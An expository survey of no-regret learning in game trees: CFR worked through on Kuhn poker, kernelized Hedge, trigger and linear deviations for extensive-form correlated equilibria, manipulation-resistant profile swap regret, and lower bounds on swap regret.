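The payoffs that a local learner receives at j depend on the player's own later decisions, which are changing too. This does no harm, because a no-regret rule works against any sequence of payoffs. Zinkevich and colleagues used regret matching, which plays each action with a probability proportional to its positive accumulated regret, and plays uniformly if no action has any. If payoffs span a range Δ and the player has |J| information sets with at most A actions each, the regret after T rounds is at most

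Δ · |J| · √(A · T).

### A round of CFR in Kuhn poker

In the first round, both players choose each action with equal probability at every decision point. Suppose the first player has the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. The opponent holds the Jack or the King. Each of those deals has probability 1/6, and the opponent bets after a check half the time with either card, so q = 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for an average of 0. The current strategy folds half the time and calls half the time, so it earns −1/2 on average. The regret for calling is therefore 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and for folding it is −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so the player always calls at this point in the second round.

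At the first decision with the Queen, q is 1/3. Betting earns 1/2 on average against this opponent, checking earns −1/4, and the current mixture earns 1/8. The regret for betting is 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8, and for checking it is −1/8, so the player always bets here in the second round. Such jumps become rarer as regrets accumulate. If the total regrets were later 0.3 for one action and 0.1 for the other, the player would choose them 75% and 25% of the time.

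In the same example, the best fixed plan with the Queen was to bet, which would have gained 1/8. The theorem's bound is the sum of the positive local regrets, 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24. It is loose because it includes the regret for not calling, although a player who bets never reaches that decision.

This looseness builds up over many rounds. Payoffs in Kuhn poker run from −2 to 2, so the general bound on the average regret is 4 × 6 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T. It guarantees an average regret of 0.01 only after 11.5 million rounds. In practice, CFR does much better. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² game states and 57 million information sets. To save time, the program drew one deal per round, so it visited only 18,496 states in each. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the resulting strategy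 would have lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to the best possible opponent in the simplified game. If each player had half of the information sets, the general bound after that many rounds would still be more than 600 times the range of payoffs, so it guaranteed nothing. The researchers had a tighter bound for poker, which does not depend on how finely the simplified game distinguishes between cards.

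CFR returns the average of the sequence-form vectors across rounds. At each information set, the resulting behavioural strategy is an average of the strategies from each round, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier moves in that round led there. In two-player zero-sum games, the two players' averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

### What separate averages lose with more players

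CFR's regret bound holds whatever the other players do. So if everyone uses CFR, their average joint play approaches a normal-form CCE of the game, however many players there are.

The standard CFR programs do not record joint play, however. They store one average strategy per player, which saves a great deal of memory. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, give a small game in which this loses the equilibrium, even with two players and no tree:

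| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| R | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both players choose L in even rounds and R in odd rounds. Each earns 1 in every round, which is the maximum, so neither has any regret. The joint average is a CCE that puts probability 1/2 on both playing L and 1/2 on both playing R. The separate averages have each player choosing L and R with equal probability. If they do so independently, each of the four cells has probability 1/4 and each player earns 3/4 on average. A player who always chose L would earn 1, so this is not a CCE.

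No way of averaging each player's strategies separately can fix this for all games. Independent strategies that form a CCE are also a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by deviating alone. A rule whose separate averages quickly approached a CCE in every game would therefore be a fast method for a PPAD-hard problem. Averaging over a player's own information sets failed for a different reason, and weighting by the player's own probabilities was enough to fix it.

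Celli and colleagues proposed two ways to keep track of joint play in a tree. In CFR-S, every player draws a whole plan from their current strategy in each round and updates against the plans that the others drew. The record of drawn plans converges to the set of CCEs, with an average regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. CFR-Jr avoids the random draws. In each round, it converts a player's behaviour strategy into a short list of weighted plans:

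1. Write down, for each ending, the probability that the player's own choices contribute to it.
2. Find the plan for which the smallest of these numbers, among the endings the plan can lead to, is as large as possible. Add it to the list with that smallest number as its weight.
3. Subtract the weight from all the endings that the plan can lead to, and repeat until nothing is left.

Every pass reduces the weight left on at least one ending to zero, so the list never has more plans than the tree has endings. For the strategy in the table above, the first plan is to bet with the Jack and the Queen and to check and then call with the King, and its weight is 0.5. The procedure ends after listing seven of the 27 plans.

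In three-player Kuhn poker with six cards, CFR-Jr took 13 seconds to come within 0.5% of the payoff range of a CCE, while CFR-S took more than nine hours. Ordinary CFR with separate averages did far worse than either in a non-zero-sum two-player version of the card game Goofspiel. The paper describes CFR-Jr as consistently faster than CFR-S, but in its results for four Goofspiel games, CFR-S came within 0.05% in less than 18 hours and CFR-Jr did not do so within 24.

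Players who learn in this way reach some CCE, but it need not be a good one. In a normal-form game, a linear program finds the CCE with the highest total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the table. Celli and colleagues proved that, for trees with three or more players, counting chance as a player, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed polynomial fraction of the best total unless P = NP. On that condition the gap between trees and tables is permanent, though it concerns finding the best equilibrium and not the speed of reaching one. Their proof encodes a logical formula in a game. Player 1 can leave at once, which gives a total payoff close to zero. Otherwise chance picks a clause of the formula, player 1 names a term in it that should be true, and player 2 decides whether the variable in that term is true. A CCE in which both earn 1 exists exactly if some assignment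 of truth values satisfies the whole formula. If none does, player 1 leaves in every CCE. A polynomial-time method with such a guarantee could tell the two cases apart and so solve an NP-complete problem. In the ten test games for which they report the comparison, CFR-Jr's equilibria achieved between 73% and 100% of the best total.

### Running Hedge over all plans at once

Hedge run on the table of plans has a better regret guarantee than CFR, but the table can be too large to list. In Kuhn poker, with 27 plans and payoffs from −2 to 2, Hedge's average regret is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after about 264,000 rounds, compared with 11.5 million for CFR. Gabriele Farina, Chung-Wei Lee, Haipeng Luo and Christian Kroer showed in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* that a player can run Hedge exactly without listing the plans.

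Their method relies on two properties of the sequence form. A plan, written in sequence form, consists only of zeros and ones, with a one for each action that the plan calls for if the other players' moves allow it. And because payoffs are linear, the total payoff of a plan is a sum over its ones. Hedge weights each plan by the exponential of its total payoff, and the exponential of a sum is a product. So give each action a weight of its own,

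b[ja] = exp(η · U[ja]),

where U[ja] is the total payoff so far from endings at which ja was the player's last action, weighted by the probabilities of chance and the other players. The Hedge weight of a plan is then the product of the b's of its actions.

Hedge also needs the sum of these weights over all plans. Working backwards from the end of the tree, one computes for each information set

K(j) = Σₐ b[ja] · Π K(j′),

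where the product runs over the player's information sets j′ that come directly after ja, and equals 1 if there are none. The player should choose a at j with probability b[ja] · Π K(j′) / K(j). This works because a plan's choices after different cards or signals are independent of one another, so that the sum over all combinations equals the product of separate sums.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the second player starts by choosing uniformly. With the Queen, the first player's payoffs from that round are 1/6 for betting, 0 for checking when the opponent also checks, −1/6 for checking and then folding, and 0 for checking and then calling. If η is set so that a payoff of 1/6 doubles an action's weight, the weights become 2 for betting, 1 for checking, 1/2 for folding and 1 for calling. The sum after a check is K = 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and the sum at the first decision is K = 1 × 3/2 + 2 = 7/2. In the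 next round, the player bets with probability 2/(7/2) = 4/7 and, after a check, calls with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3. For one card, listing the three plans would be just as easy. For all three cards, the total over 27 plans is the product of the three first-decision sums, one per card. With 52 cards, 52 small sums replace a single sum over about 6 × 10²⁴ plans.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of the player's actions in the tree. Optimistic Hedge works the same way, with the latest payoffs counted twice in the b's. The play is exactly what Optimistic Hedge would produce on the table, so every guarantee for Optimistic Hedge in normal-form games also holds in trees, with the number of plans in place of the number of actions.

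The number of plans is exponential, but its logarithm is not. Let Q be the largest number of ones in any plan, counting the entry for ∅. For the first player in Kuhn poker, Q is 7, reached by a plan that checks every card. A player with at most A actions at each information set has at most A^Q plans, so the logarithm is at most Q · log A. Farina and his co-authors obtained a regret of order √(Q · log A · T) against arbitrary opponents, compared with Q · √(A · T) for CFR. When all n players use the optimistic version, the bound by Daskalakis and colleagues gives each player a regret of order n · Q · log A · log⁴T. The earlier optimistic methods for trees that needed only linear time per round had regret bounds of order T^(1/4).

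The four researchers tested the method on three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker and of Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with two betting rounds. The highest regret of any player levelled off under the method but kept growing under two versions of CFR. With the largest of the four learning rates, however, play diverged in three-player Leduc poker. All four rates were above the range that the theorem covers, so these tests do not check it directly. The smallest, 0.1, is equivalent to between 0.6 and 2.8 once payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The paper describes the conversion as going the other way.) Regret also cannot be expected to level off in every game. Dagan and colleagues showed that Optimistic Hedge with a fixed rate builds up an exponentially large regret in some three-player games, and all of those games can be written as trees.

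### Which fast rates carry over to trees

If a bound depends on the number of actions d only through log d, and the algorithm has an efficient version for trees, then the bound carries over with d replaced by the number of plans and log d by Q · log A. Ha and Luo list which of the fast algorithms have such a version. The right-hand column below is inferred from their list and the limit on the number of plans, and it leaves out constant factors.

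| Algorithm | Regret with d actions | Regret in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Hedge, rate matched to T | √n · log d · log T | √n · Q · log A · log T |
| CAOH (Ha and Luo) | √n · log d | √n · Q · log A |
| HOOD | n³ · log²d | n³ · Q² · log²A |
| MORM | √n · log d | no efficient version known |
| Optimistic Hedge, fixed rate, two players (Dagan and colleagues) | d · log d | exponential in the tree |

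In the last row, the two-player guarantee requires a learning rate proportional to 1/d, with no logarithm. When d is the number of plans, this rate is so small that the player's strategy would hardly change.

CAOH adjusts its learning rate according to a softened form of regret, which contains a sum of exponentials over all plans. In a tree, the recursion for K computes exactly this sum, so the adjustment takes almost no extra computation. Constant regret is therefore achievable in trees, with a bound that matches the best one for normal-form games in terms of n, T and the logarithm of the number of plans.

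The constant in CAOH's regret bound, 5120 √n log d, is large. In three-player Kuhn poker with six cards, the third player has four information sets for each card and therefore 2²⁴, or about 17 million, plans. The logarithm of that number is 16.6, so the bound is about 148,000 for payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after 15 million rounds, while plain Hedge, run with the same recursion, guarantees it after 83,000. CAOH's guarantee becomes better than Hedge's only after 2.6 billion rounds. In general, this takes about 52 million × n × log d rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plans as the tree grows.

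These constants probably reflect the proof more than the algorithm. Ha and Luo also ran CAOH in normal-form games with a base learning rate hundreds of times higher than their theorem allows, and its regret stayed far below that of Optimistic Hedge with a fixed rate. However, nobody has proved a better constant for CAOH.

Another way to get fast rates is to avoid plans. Ha describes a 2022 algorithm, LRL-OFTRL, with regret of order n · d · log T in normal-form games. The algorithm also works when each player chooses from an arbitrary convex set, and sequence-form strategies form such a set. In the sequence form, d should become the number of a player's actions in the tree, which is 12 for each player in Kuhn poker, possibly with further factors for the size of the set. The bound would be useless if d were the number of plans. LRL-OFTRL requires solving a small optimisation problem each round,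 whereas Optimistic Hedge and CAOH use explicit formulas.

For external regret, the theory of extensive-form games now trails that of normal-form games only in its constants, and MORM is the main example. Its bound of 96 √n (2 + log d) would be about 3,100 in the three-player Kuhn game, nearly fifty times lower than CAOH's, and would become better than plain Hedge's guarantee after little more than a million rounds. But MORM's weights are not exponentials of total payoffs and do not split into the product over a plan's actions that the recursion requires. It is unclear whether another shortcut exists.

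## Correlated equilibria in game trees and the learning rules that reach them

In a normal-form game, players with low swap regret reach a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a CCE. Game trees have several counterparts of that equilibrium, because a mediator's advice can arrive all at once or one move at a time, and a player who ignores one recommendation may or may not receive the next. Françoise Forges gave five definitions in 1993, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recall, and theorists have added more since. Researchers have found efficient learning rules that reach some of these equilibria but not others.

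### Five ways of taking advice

In each version below, the mediator's distribution over joint plans is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating in the way described while the others follow their recommendations.

| Equilibrium | What a deviating player can do |
|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) | Read the whole recommended plan, then replace it by any rule |
| Linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) | Replace the plan by any rule that is linear in the sequence form |
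| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) | Obey until a particular move is recommended, then act freely and hear no more |
| Extensive-form CCE | On reaching an information set, decide to act freely and hear no more, before learning which move the mediator recommends there |
| Normal-form CCE | Decide before the game to hear nothing |

*Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the EFCE, in which a mediator recommends a move only when the player reaches the relevant information set, and a player who disobeys gets no further advice. Losing the advice makes disobedience less attractive, so more distributions qualify as equilibria. Under other definitions, advice continues after disobedience. In the forgiving correlated equilibrium of *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (2022), players want to obey at every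 information set, whether or not they obeyed earlier.

The table runs from the smallest set of equilibria to the largest. An NFCE must withstand every replacement rule, so it is also an LCE. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) writes each deviation in the definition of the EFCE as a matrix acting on sequence-form vectors. These deviations are therefore linear, so every LCE is an EFCE.

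The remaining steps follow by adding the gains from separate deviations. A player who ignores the mediator at information set j before hearing the advice is combining several EFCE deviations, one for each move the mediator might have recommended there. Only one of those moves can be recommended at a time, so the total gain is the sum of the separate gains, and it cannot be positive if none of them is. Similarly, ignoring all advice from the outset amounts to ignoring it at each of the player's first information sets. In a normal-form game, each player has one information set, so the first three notions become the ordinary correlated equilibrium and the last two become the ordinary CCE.

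### A job application

*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) retells a signalling game from von Stengel and Forges as a job application. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant applies by letter or by email, and this choice doesn't affect the payoffs. The company sees which one was used, then hires or rejects the applicant. Suppose that hiring a strong applicant gives the applicant 4 and the company 10, hiring a weak one gives the applicant 6 and the company 0, and rejecting either gives the applicant 0 and the company 6.

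A mediator can help by tossing a coin to choose "letter" or "email" as the password. The mediator advises the company to hire an applicant who uses the password and to reject anyone else. It tells a strong applicant the password, and tells a weak applicant the password with probability q and the wrong channel otherwise. If everyone obeys, a strong applicant earns 4, a weak one earns 6q on average, and the company earns 8 − 3q.

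The scheme is an EFCE when q is between 1/2 and 2/3. An applicant who uses the password is strong with probability 1/(1 + q), so hiring earns the company 10/(1 + q) on average. This is at least 6, the payoff from rejecting, if q is at most 2/3. An applicant who uses the other channel is certainly weak, so the company is right to reject. Weak applicants see only their own advice. They get the job with probability q if they follow it and 1 − q if they do the opposite, so they follow it if q is at least 1/2. With q = 1/2, the company earns 6.5 and the applicant earns 3.5 on average over the two types.

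None of these schemes is an NFCE. An applicant who reads the whole plan before the game knows what a strong applicant would have heard, and a weak one can copy it. No other scheme does better:

1. In any NFCE, strong and weak applicants must have the same probability p of getting the job, since otherwise one type would copy the other.
2. The company then earns 10p/2 on strong applicants plus 6(1 − p), which comes to 6 − p.
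3. Rejecting everyone earns the company 6, so p must be 0.

In every NFCE of this game, the company hires nobody. The same is true of every LCE, because having a weak applicant copy a strong one is a linear rule. It sets the numbers that describe the weak applicant's behaviour equal to those that describe the strong one's.

A normal-form CCE is easier to satisfy. Before learning their type, an applicant compares obeying, which earns (4 + 6q)/2, with always using the same channel, which leads to a job half the time and earns 2.5. Obeying is at least as good if q is 1/6 or more. At q = 1/6, a weak applicant would gain 2 by ignoring the mediator, but a strong one would lose 2, and the applicant must decide before knowing their type. In an extensive-form CCE, the applicant decides after learning their type, so q must again be at least 1/2. The extensive-form CCE coincides with the EFCE in this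 game because every decision is a final choice between two options, so a company that decides to reject whatever the advice departs from it only when the advice is to hire.

### The recipe for Φ-regret

Each row of the table corresponds to a set Φ of replacement rules, and players with low Φ-regret reach the matching equilibrium. In 2008, Gordon, Greenwald and Marks published a general way to lower Φ-regret, using an ordinary no-regret learner whose options are the rules in Φ. We write uₜ(x) for what strategy x would have earned against the other players' strategies in round t.

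1. The learner chooses a rule φₜ, which may be a weighted mixture of rules in Φ.
2. The player finds a strategy xₜ that this rule leaves unchanged, so that φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ, and plays it.
3. After the round, the player tells the learner what each rule φ would have earned, namely uₜ(φ(xₜ)).

The learner's own external regret is

max over φ of Σₜ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(φₜ(xₜ))].

By step 2, φₜ(xₜ) is the strategy the player used, so this expression is the player's Φ-regret. If the learner's regret vanishes, so does the Φ-regret.

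The Blum–Mansour method for normal-form games follows this recipe. The proposals from its copies of the algorithm together make up the rule, and the stationary distribution is the rule's fixed point, the strategy it leaves unchanged. If Φ contains only rules of the form "always play x̂", the fixed point is x̂ itself, and the recipe reduces to ordinary no-regret learning.

In a game tree, the player needs both a learner that can handle a very large set of rules and a fast way to find fixed points. How hard each is depends on Φ.

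### Trigger deviations

A trigger deviation consists of an information set j, an action a and a continuation strategy. The player obeys the mediator until the recommendation at j is a, and from then on follows the continuation strategy, starting with the move at j. Trigger regret is Φ-regret where Φ is the set of all trigger deviations. If no player's trigger regret exceeds R after T rounds, their average joint play is an EFCE up to an error of R/T. The proof is the same as for external regret and CCE, except that a trigger deviation replaces "always play x̂".

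Celli and Farina based the first learning rule for the EFCE on trigger regret, using several small learners at each information set, and proved that it converges in the limit. Farina and colleagues then rebuilt the rule with the method above and bounded the number of rounds it needs.

1. For each trigger (j, a), a separate copy of CFR learns which continuation strategy to use from j onwards. Its payoffs are multiplied by xₜ[ja], the sequence-form probability of a at j.
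2. One more learner, which uses regret matching, divides a total weight of 1 among the triggers.
3. The weighted mixture of trigger deviations is the rule φₜ. The player works out its fixed point from the top of the tree downwards. At each information set, this means finding the stationary distribution of a small matrix with one row and one column per action.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker, when the first player holds the Queen, that player's learners put weight 1/2 on the deviation "if told to bet, check and then call", 1/3 on "if told to check, bet", and 1/6 on "if told to call, fold". Let b be the probability of betting. The mixture moves half of b to checking and a third of 1 − b to betting. It leaves b unchanged when b/2 = (1 − b)/3, so b = 2/5.

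Let f be the probability of checking and then folding. The first deviation does not change f, the second reduces it to 0 because the player never checks, and the third raises it to 3/5 because the player folds after every check. The fixed point therefore satisfies f = f/2 + 0 + (1/6)(3/5), which gives f = 1/5. In the next round the player bets the Queen 40% of the time and, after checking, folds to a third of all bets.

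If payoffs span a range Δ and the player's sequence-form vector has S entries, trigger regret after T rounds is at most

2 · Δ · S · √T.

In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4 and S is 13, so the bound guarantees an average trigger regret of 0.01 after about 108 million rounds, more than nine times as many as CFR's general bound requires for external regret. If the players draw whole plans at random instead of playing their mixtures, the bound on total regret grows by Δ√(8T log(1/δ)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 99% confidence about one player's regret, the number of rounds rises to about 165 million. The time per round grows roughly with the square of S.

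Computing an EFCE without learning also takes polynomial time, but Farina and colleagues say that the existing methods cannot scale beyond toy problems.

Optimism speeds up these rules as well, but this is harder to prove because each player's strategy is now the fixed point of a rule. A small change in the rule might move the fixed point a long way, which would make the other players' forecasts inaccurate. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) reached trigger regret of order T^(1/4) when all players use the method. *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) lowered this to log T. Its proof expresses the fixed point through polynomials in the learners' outputs, whose degree depends only on the depth of the tree and the number of actions. Small relative changes in the outputs then cause only small relative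 changes in the strategy.

These guarantees assume complete feedback after each round. Ziang Song, Song Mei and Yu Bai showed in 2022 that players can also learn an EFCE when they see only what happens in the games they play. For a player with X information sets and A actions at each, the number of games needed for an error of ε is of order X · A²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Song, Mei and Bai also defined a stricter equilibrium in which a player can hear and disobey up to K recommendations. The EFCE is the case K = 1, and increasing K by one multiplies the bound by A.

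### Linear rules

To gain by deviating, the weak applicant has to use advice meant for a strong one. Trigger deviations don't allow this, but linear deviations do. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) describes linear deviations in games where a player learns a type and then chooses once between two actions. The deviator may name any one type, hear the recommendation for it, and then choose an action for their real type.

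Polynomially many linear constraints describe the set of all linear rules that turn strategies into strategies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Farina and Pipis used the recipe in 2023 to bring average linear swap regret down to ε in poly(N)/ε² rounds, where N is the size of the player's decision tree. Computing the fixed point takes more work than for trigger deviations, because the player has to solve a linear system that covers the whole tree at once.

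The stronger guarantee also came with a slower rate in self-play. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, reported that no bound better than √T was known for linear swap regret in general convex games, a class that includes game trees. In 2026, Pollatos and Marchesi proved a better bound for polyhedral games, which also include game trees.

### Rules that combine several recommendations

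A linear rule still cannot combine two pieces of advice. Suppose a player can be of three types, and only the third has anything at stake. Type 3 wins 1 if it shows the same side of a coin as the opponent, who always earns the same amount. The mediator tosses two fair coins and tells type 1 one result and type 2 the other. It tells the opponent "heads" if the two results agree and "tails" if they differ. It tells type 3 an unrelated random side, so type 3 wins half the time.

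Neither coin alone gives any information about the opponent's choice, so no linear rule helps type 3, and the distribution is an LCE. It is not an NFCE, because a deviator who knows both recommendations can work out the opponent's side and win every time. With 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the opponent's side is b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂, which has degree 2 because the last term multiplies the two recommendations.

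Zhang and colleagues studied deviation rules between the linear ones and the full set. In one family, a deviator can consult k mediators during the game, each of which gives the recommendations for one line of play. One mediator corresponds to the linear rules and N mediators to all rules. The number of rounds needed is of order N^(O(k))/ε², so each extra mediator raises the exponent of N. In another family, the rules are polynomials of degree k. In a tree of depth d with two actions per decision, the number of rounds needed is N^(O(kd)³)/ε². For a fixed k, this is polynomial if the tree is shallow, but not for trees in general. The researchers had expected even k = 2 to be out of reach for small errors.

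Non-linear rules cause trouble at step 2 of the recipe. Zhang and colleagues proved that the learning problem is PPAD-hard even for rules of degree 2 if the player has to choose a behaviour strategy. Under a non-linear rule, a behaviour strategy no longer determines the rule's output. If types 1 and 2 each show heads half the time, their choices may always agree or always differ, and the rule b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ gives heads in one case and tails in the other.

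The remedy is to let the player choose a distribution over plans, and to require only that the rule leaves the average plan unchanged. Payoffs are linear, so only the average matters. Zhang and colleagues call such a distribution a fixed point in expectation, and finding one approximately is easy:

1. Start with any strategy x₁ and draw a random plan whose average is x₁.
2. Apply φ to the plan, and let x₂ be the average result. Repeat to get x₃, and so on up to x_L.
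3. Choose one of the L steps at random and play a plan drawn from that step.

Applying φ to the plan at each step gives the plan at the next step. Over L steps, the average plans before and after applying φ therefore differ only in their first and last terms, which leaves an error of order 1/L. For the rule "show the other side of the coin", starting from heads, the plans alternate between heads and tails, and the two averages are equal after any even number of steps.

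The dimension of a set of rules is how many numbers it takes to specify one rule in the set. For degree-k polynomial rules, it is roughly N^(k+1), the number of coefficients. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and six co-authors gave an efficient learning algorithm in 2025 for any set of polynomial dimension. A deviator may then use any polynomially large family of features of the recommended plan, such as the products of any two recommendations, and the tree no longer has to be shallow. The algorithm again looks for fixed points in expectation.

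Cai and colleagues note that the algorithms for linear and low-dimensional rules rely on complicated subroutines that may be impractical for large problems. A simpler family of algorithms from 2026 still has to solve a zero-sum game in every round.

Cai and colleagues also proved a stronger guarantee than low external regret for online gradient descent, a standard method that moves the strategy a small step in the direction of higher payoff each round. The method keeps what they call proximal regret at order √T, without a learner over rules or a fixed-point computation. Proximal regret is measured against rules that replace the strategy x with the point x′ that minimises f(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖², for some function f. These include all constant rules and, up to a simple reduction, all linear rules whose matrix is symmetric. The theorem covers convex games, including game trees, but its proof does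 not show that gradient descent lowers trigger regret, so it does not guarantee an EFCE.

Full swap regret covers more deviations than any of these families, and minimizing it leads to an NFCE. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues proved in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) that no learning rule can reduce average swap regret to ε in a number of rounds polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε.

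### Whether these equilibria are the right target

Correlated equilibria matter partly because uncoupled learning leads to them, whereas in general it does not lead to a Nash equilibrium. On this view, the best equilibrium to study is the most restrictive one that players can learn efficiently, so a new family of learning rules improves the prediction if it efficiently reaches a more restrictive equilibrium.

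One objection to correlated equilibrium is that it describes a mediator, and most markets and card games have none. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues separate two interpretations that coincide in normal-form games. A correlated equilibrium can be something a third party could set up, like a traffic light, or a possible result of repeated play between rational players. They show that in game trees the two interpretations lead to different sets of outcomes.

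Learning may also reach a bad outcome. Cai and colleagues point out that the worst CCE can be much worse than a Nash equilibrium. In first-price auctions where at least three bidders share the highest valuation, some CCEs, but no correlated equilibria, award the item to a bidder who values it less. A stricter equilibrium notion does not always give better results, though. In the job game, every password scheme gives the applicant and the company a combined 10, while every NFCE gives them 6. The larger equilibrium sets contain both better and worse outcomes, and a regret bound does not determine which of them learning will reach.

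Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose a different test, which concerns the learner's own interests and requires no mediator. They ask whether an opponent who understands the learning rule can exploit it. The benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a strategy that the learner knows and best-responds to.

A company that commits to a hiring policy earns at most 6, because both types of applicant will use whichever channel gives the better chance of being hired. Now suppose the company changes the password every day, strong applicants always use it, and weak ones pick a channel at random. The applicant has no trigger regret, because a weak applicant gets the job half the time whichever channel they use, yet the company earns 6.5. Low trigger regret therefore does not protect a learner from manipulation.

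Profile swap regret is the measure that does. For two players with sequence-form strategies xₜ and yₜ, it takes four steps to define:

1. For each pair of actions, one for each player, average the product of their sequence-form probabilities over all rounds. These averages determine both players' average payoffs.
2. Write the list of averages as a weighted mixture of products from some collection of strategy pairs (x, y). The pairs need not be the ones that occurred.
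3. Work out how much the learner would gain if, in each pair, they replaced x with a best response to y.
4. Take the smallest gain over all possible mixtures.

In the job game, the averages can be split in only one way, into days with "letter" as the password and days with "email". On either kind of day, a best response would earn the applicant 5 on average instead of 3.5, so profile swap regret grows by 1.5 per round.

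Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a learning rule resists manipulation if and only if its average profile swap regret goes to zero, and they gave a polynomial-time rule that keeps the total at order √T. Against this rule, an opponent can gain at most about √(dT) more than the Stackelberg value over T rounds, where d is the dimension of the game. Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even though the rule can keep it low.

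The guarantee applies to learners who see the opponent's strategy after each round. Learners who see only what each of their own strategies would have earned need a stronger condition, called polytope swap regret, and nobody knows an efficient rule that achieves it. The theory also covers only two players. With three or more, several opponents could jointly try to steer a learner, and the Stackelberg value of a single opponent is no longer an obvious benchmark.

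## What no efficient learning rule can achieve in game trees

The NFCE has a reputation for being intractable, which can mean that players need too many rounds to learn one, that computing one takes too long even when the whole game is known, or that finding the one with the highest total payoff takes too long. None of these is a problem for correlated equilibria in a normal-form game. In a game tree, no learning rule can bring swap regret close to zero against arbitrary opponents without playing exponentially many rounds. Nobody knows how hard it is to compute an NFCE, and finding the best one is at least as hard as finding the best Nash equilibrium.

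### Why the normal-form method breaks down

The Blum–Mansour method reduces average swap regret to ε in about d · log d/ε² rounds, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and d is the number of actions, or of plans in a game tree. With the 6 × 10²⁴ plans of 52-card Kuhn poker, reducing average swap regret to 0.1 would take about 4 × 10²⁸ rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Hedge avoids this problem for external regret because its bound depends only on log d. One could also run Hedge over replacement rules instead of plans, but there are d^d such rules, so the bound would depend on d · log d. That quantity is only 23 for ten actions, but in a game tree it is exponential in the size of the tree.

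A weaker measure, internal regret, compares the player only with rules that replace one particular action with another and leave the rest unchanged. Swap regret is at most d times internal regret, so in a small normal-form game low internal regret implies low swap regret. In a tree, low internal regret guarantees very little. A player who mixes evenly over all plans uses each with probability 1/d, so changing a single plan hardly matters. In the 52-card game, this player's internal regret is below 10⁻²⁴ chips per round whatever the opponent does. Yet with the highest card, the player checks and then folds to a bet a third of the time. Against an opponent who always bets after a check, a rule that turned this fold into a call in every plan would gain 1/52 of a chip per round.

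### Running Hedge at several speeds

For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds need not grow with d. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, gave an algorithm that needs only about

(16 · log d/ε²)^(2/ε)

rounds. Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich independently found a very similar one at the same time. The player runs 2/ε copies of Hedge and mixes evenly between them. With H = 16 · log d/ε², copy 1 updates after every round and starts afresh every H rounds. Copy 2 updates every H rounds and starts afresh every H² rounds. In general, copy k updates every H^(k−1) rounds and starts afresh every H^k rounds.

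Let Bₖ be what a player would have earned by using the best single action for each stretch of H^k rounds.

1. Copy k keeps the same mixture for H^(k−1) rounds at a time. A replacement rule turns it into another constant mixture, which earns at most as much as the best single action for those rounds. So copy k would have earned at most Bₖ₋₁ under any rule.
2. By Hedge's guarantee on external regret, copy k really earns at least Bₖ − εT/2 over T rounds.
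3. A replacement rule could therefore have added at most Bₖ₋₁ − Bₖ + εT/2 to what copy k earned.
4. In the average over all 2/ε copies, the intermediate B's cancel. What remains is at most (ε/2) · B₀ + εT/2, and B₀ is at most T, so the total swap regret is at most εT.

The algorithm relies on playing mixtures. A learner who has to commit to a single action in each round still needs roughly d rounds.

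In a tree, each copy runs Hedge over plans without listing them, and log d is polynomial in the size of the tree. This gave Peng and Rubinstein the first method to find an approximate NFCE in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. But the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/ε. In the 52-card game, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds for an error of half the payoff range, compared with 10²⁷ for the Blum–Mansour method. For an error of a tenth of the range, it gives 10⁹⁹ rounds, far more than the Blum–Mansour method takes.

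### A lower bound on rounds

Dagan and his three co-authors also proved that some exponential growth in the number of rounds is unavoidable in normal-form games. Until the number of rounds T reaches about a quarter of the number of actions, an adversary can keep any learner's average swap regret above the order of 1/(log T)⁵. A learner can play that many rounds if the game lists its actions. In a game tree, where each plan counts as an action, a quarter of the number of plans is too many rounds to play.

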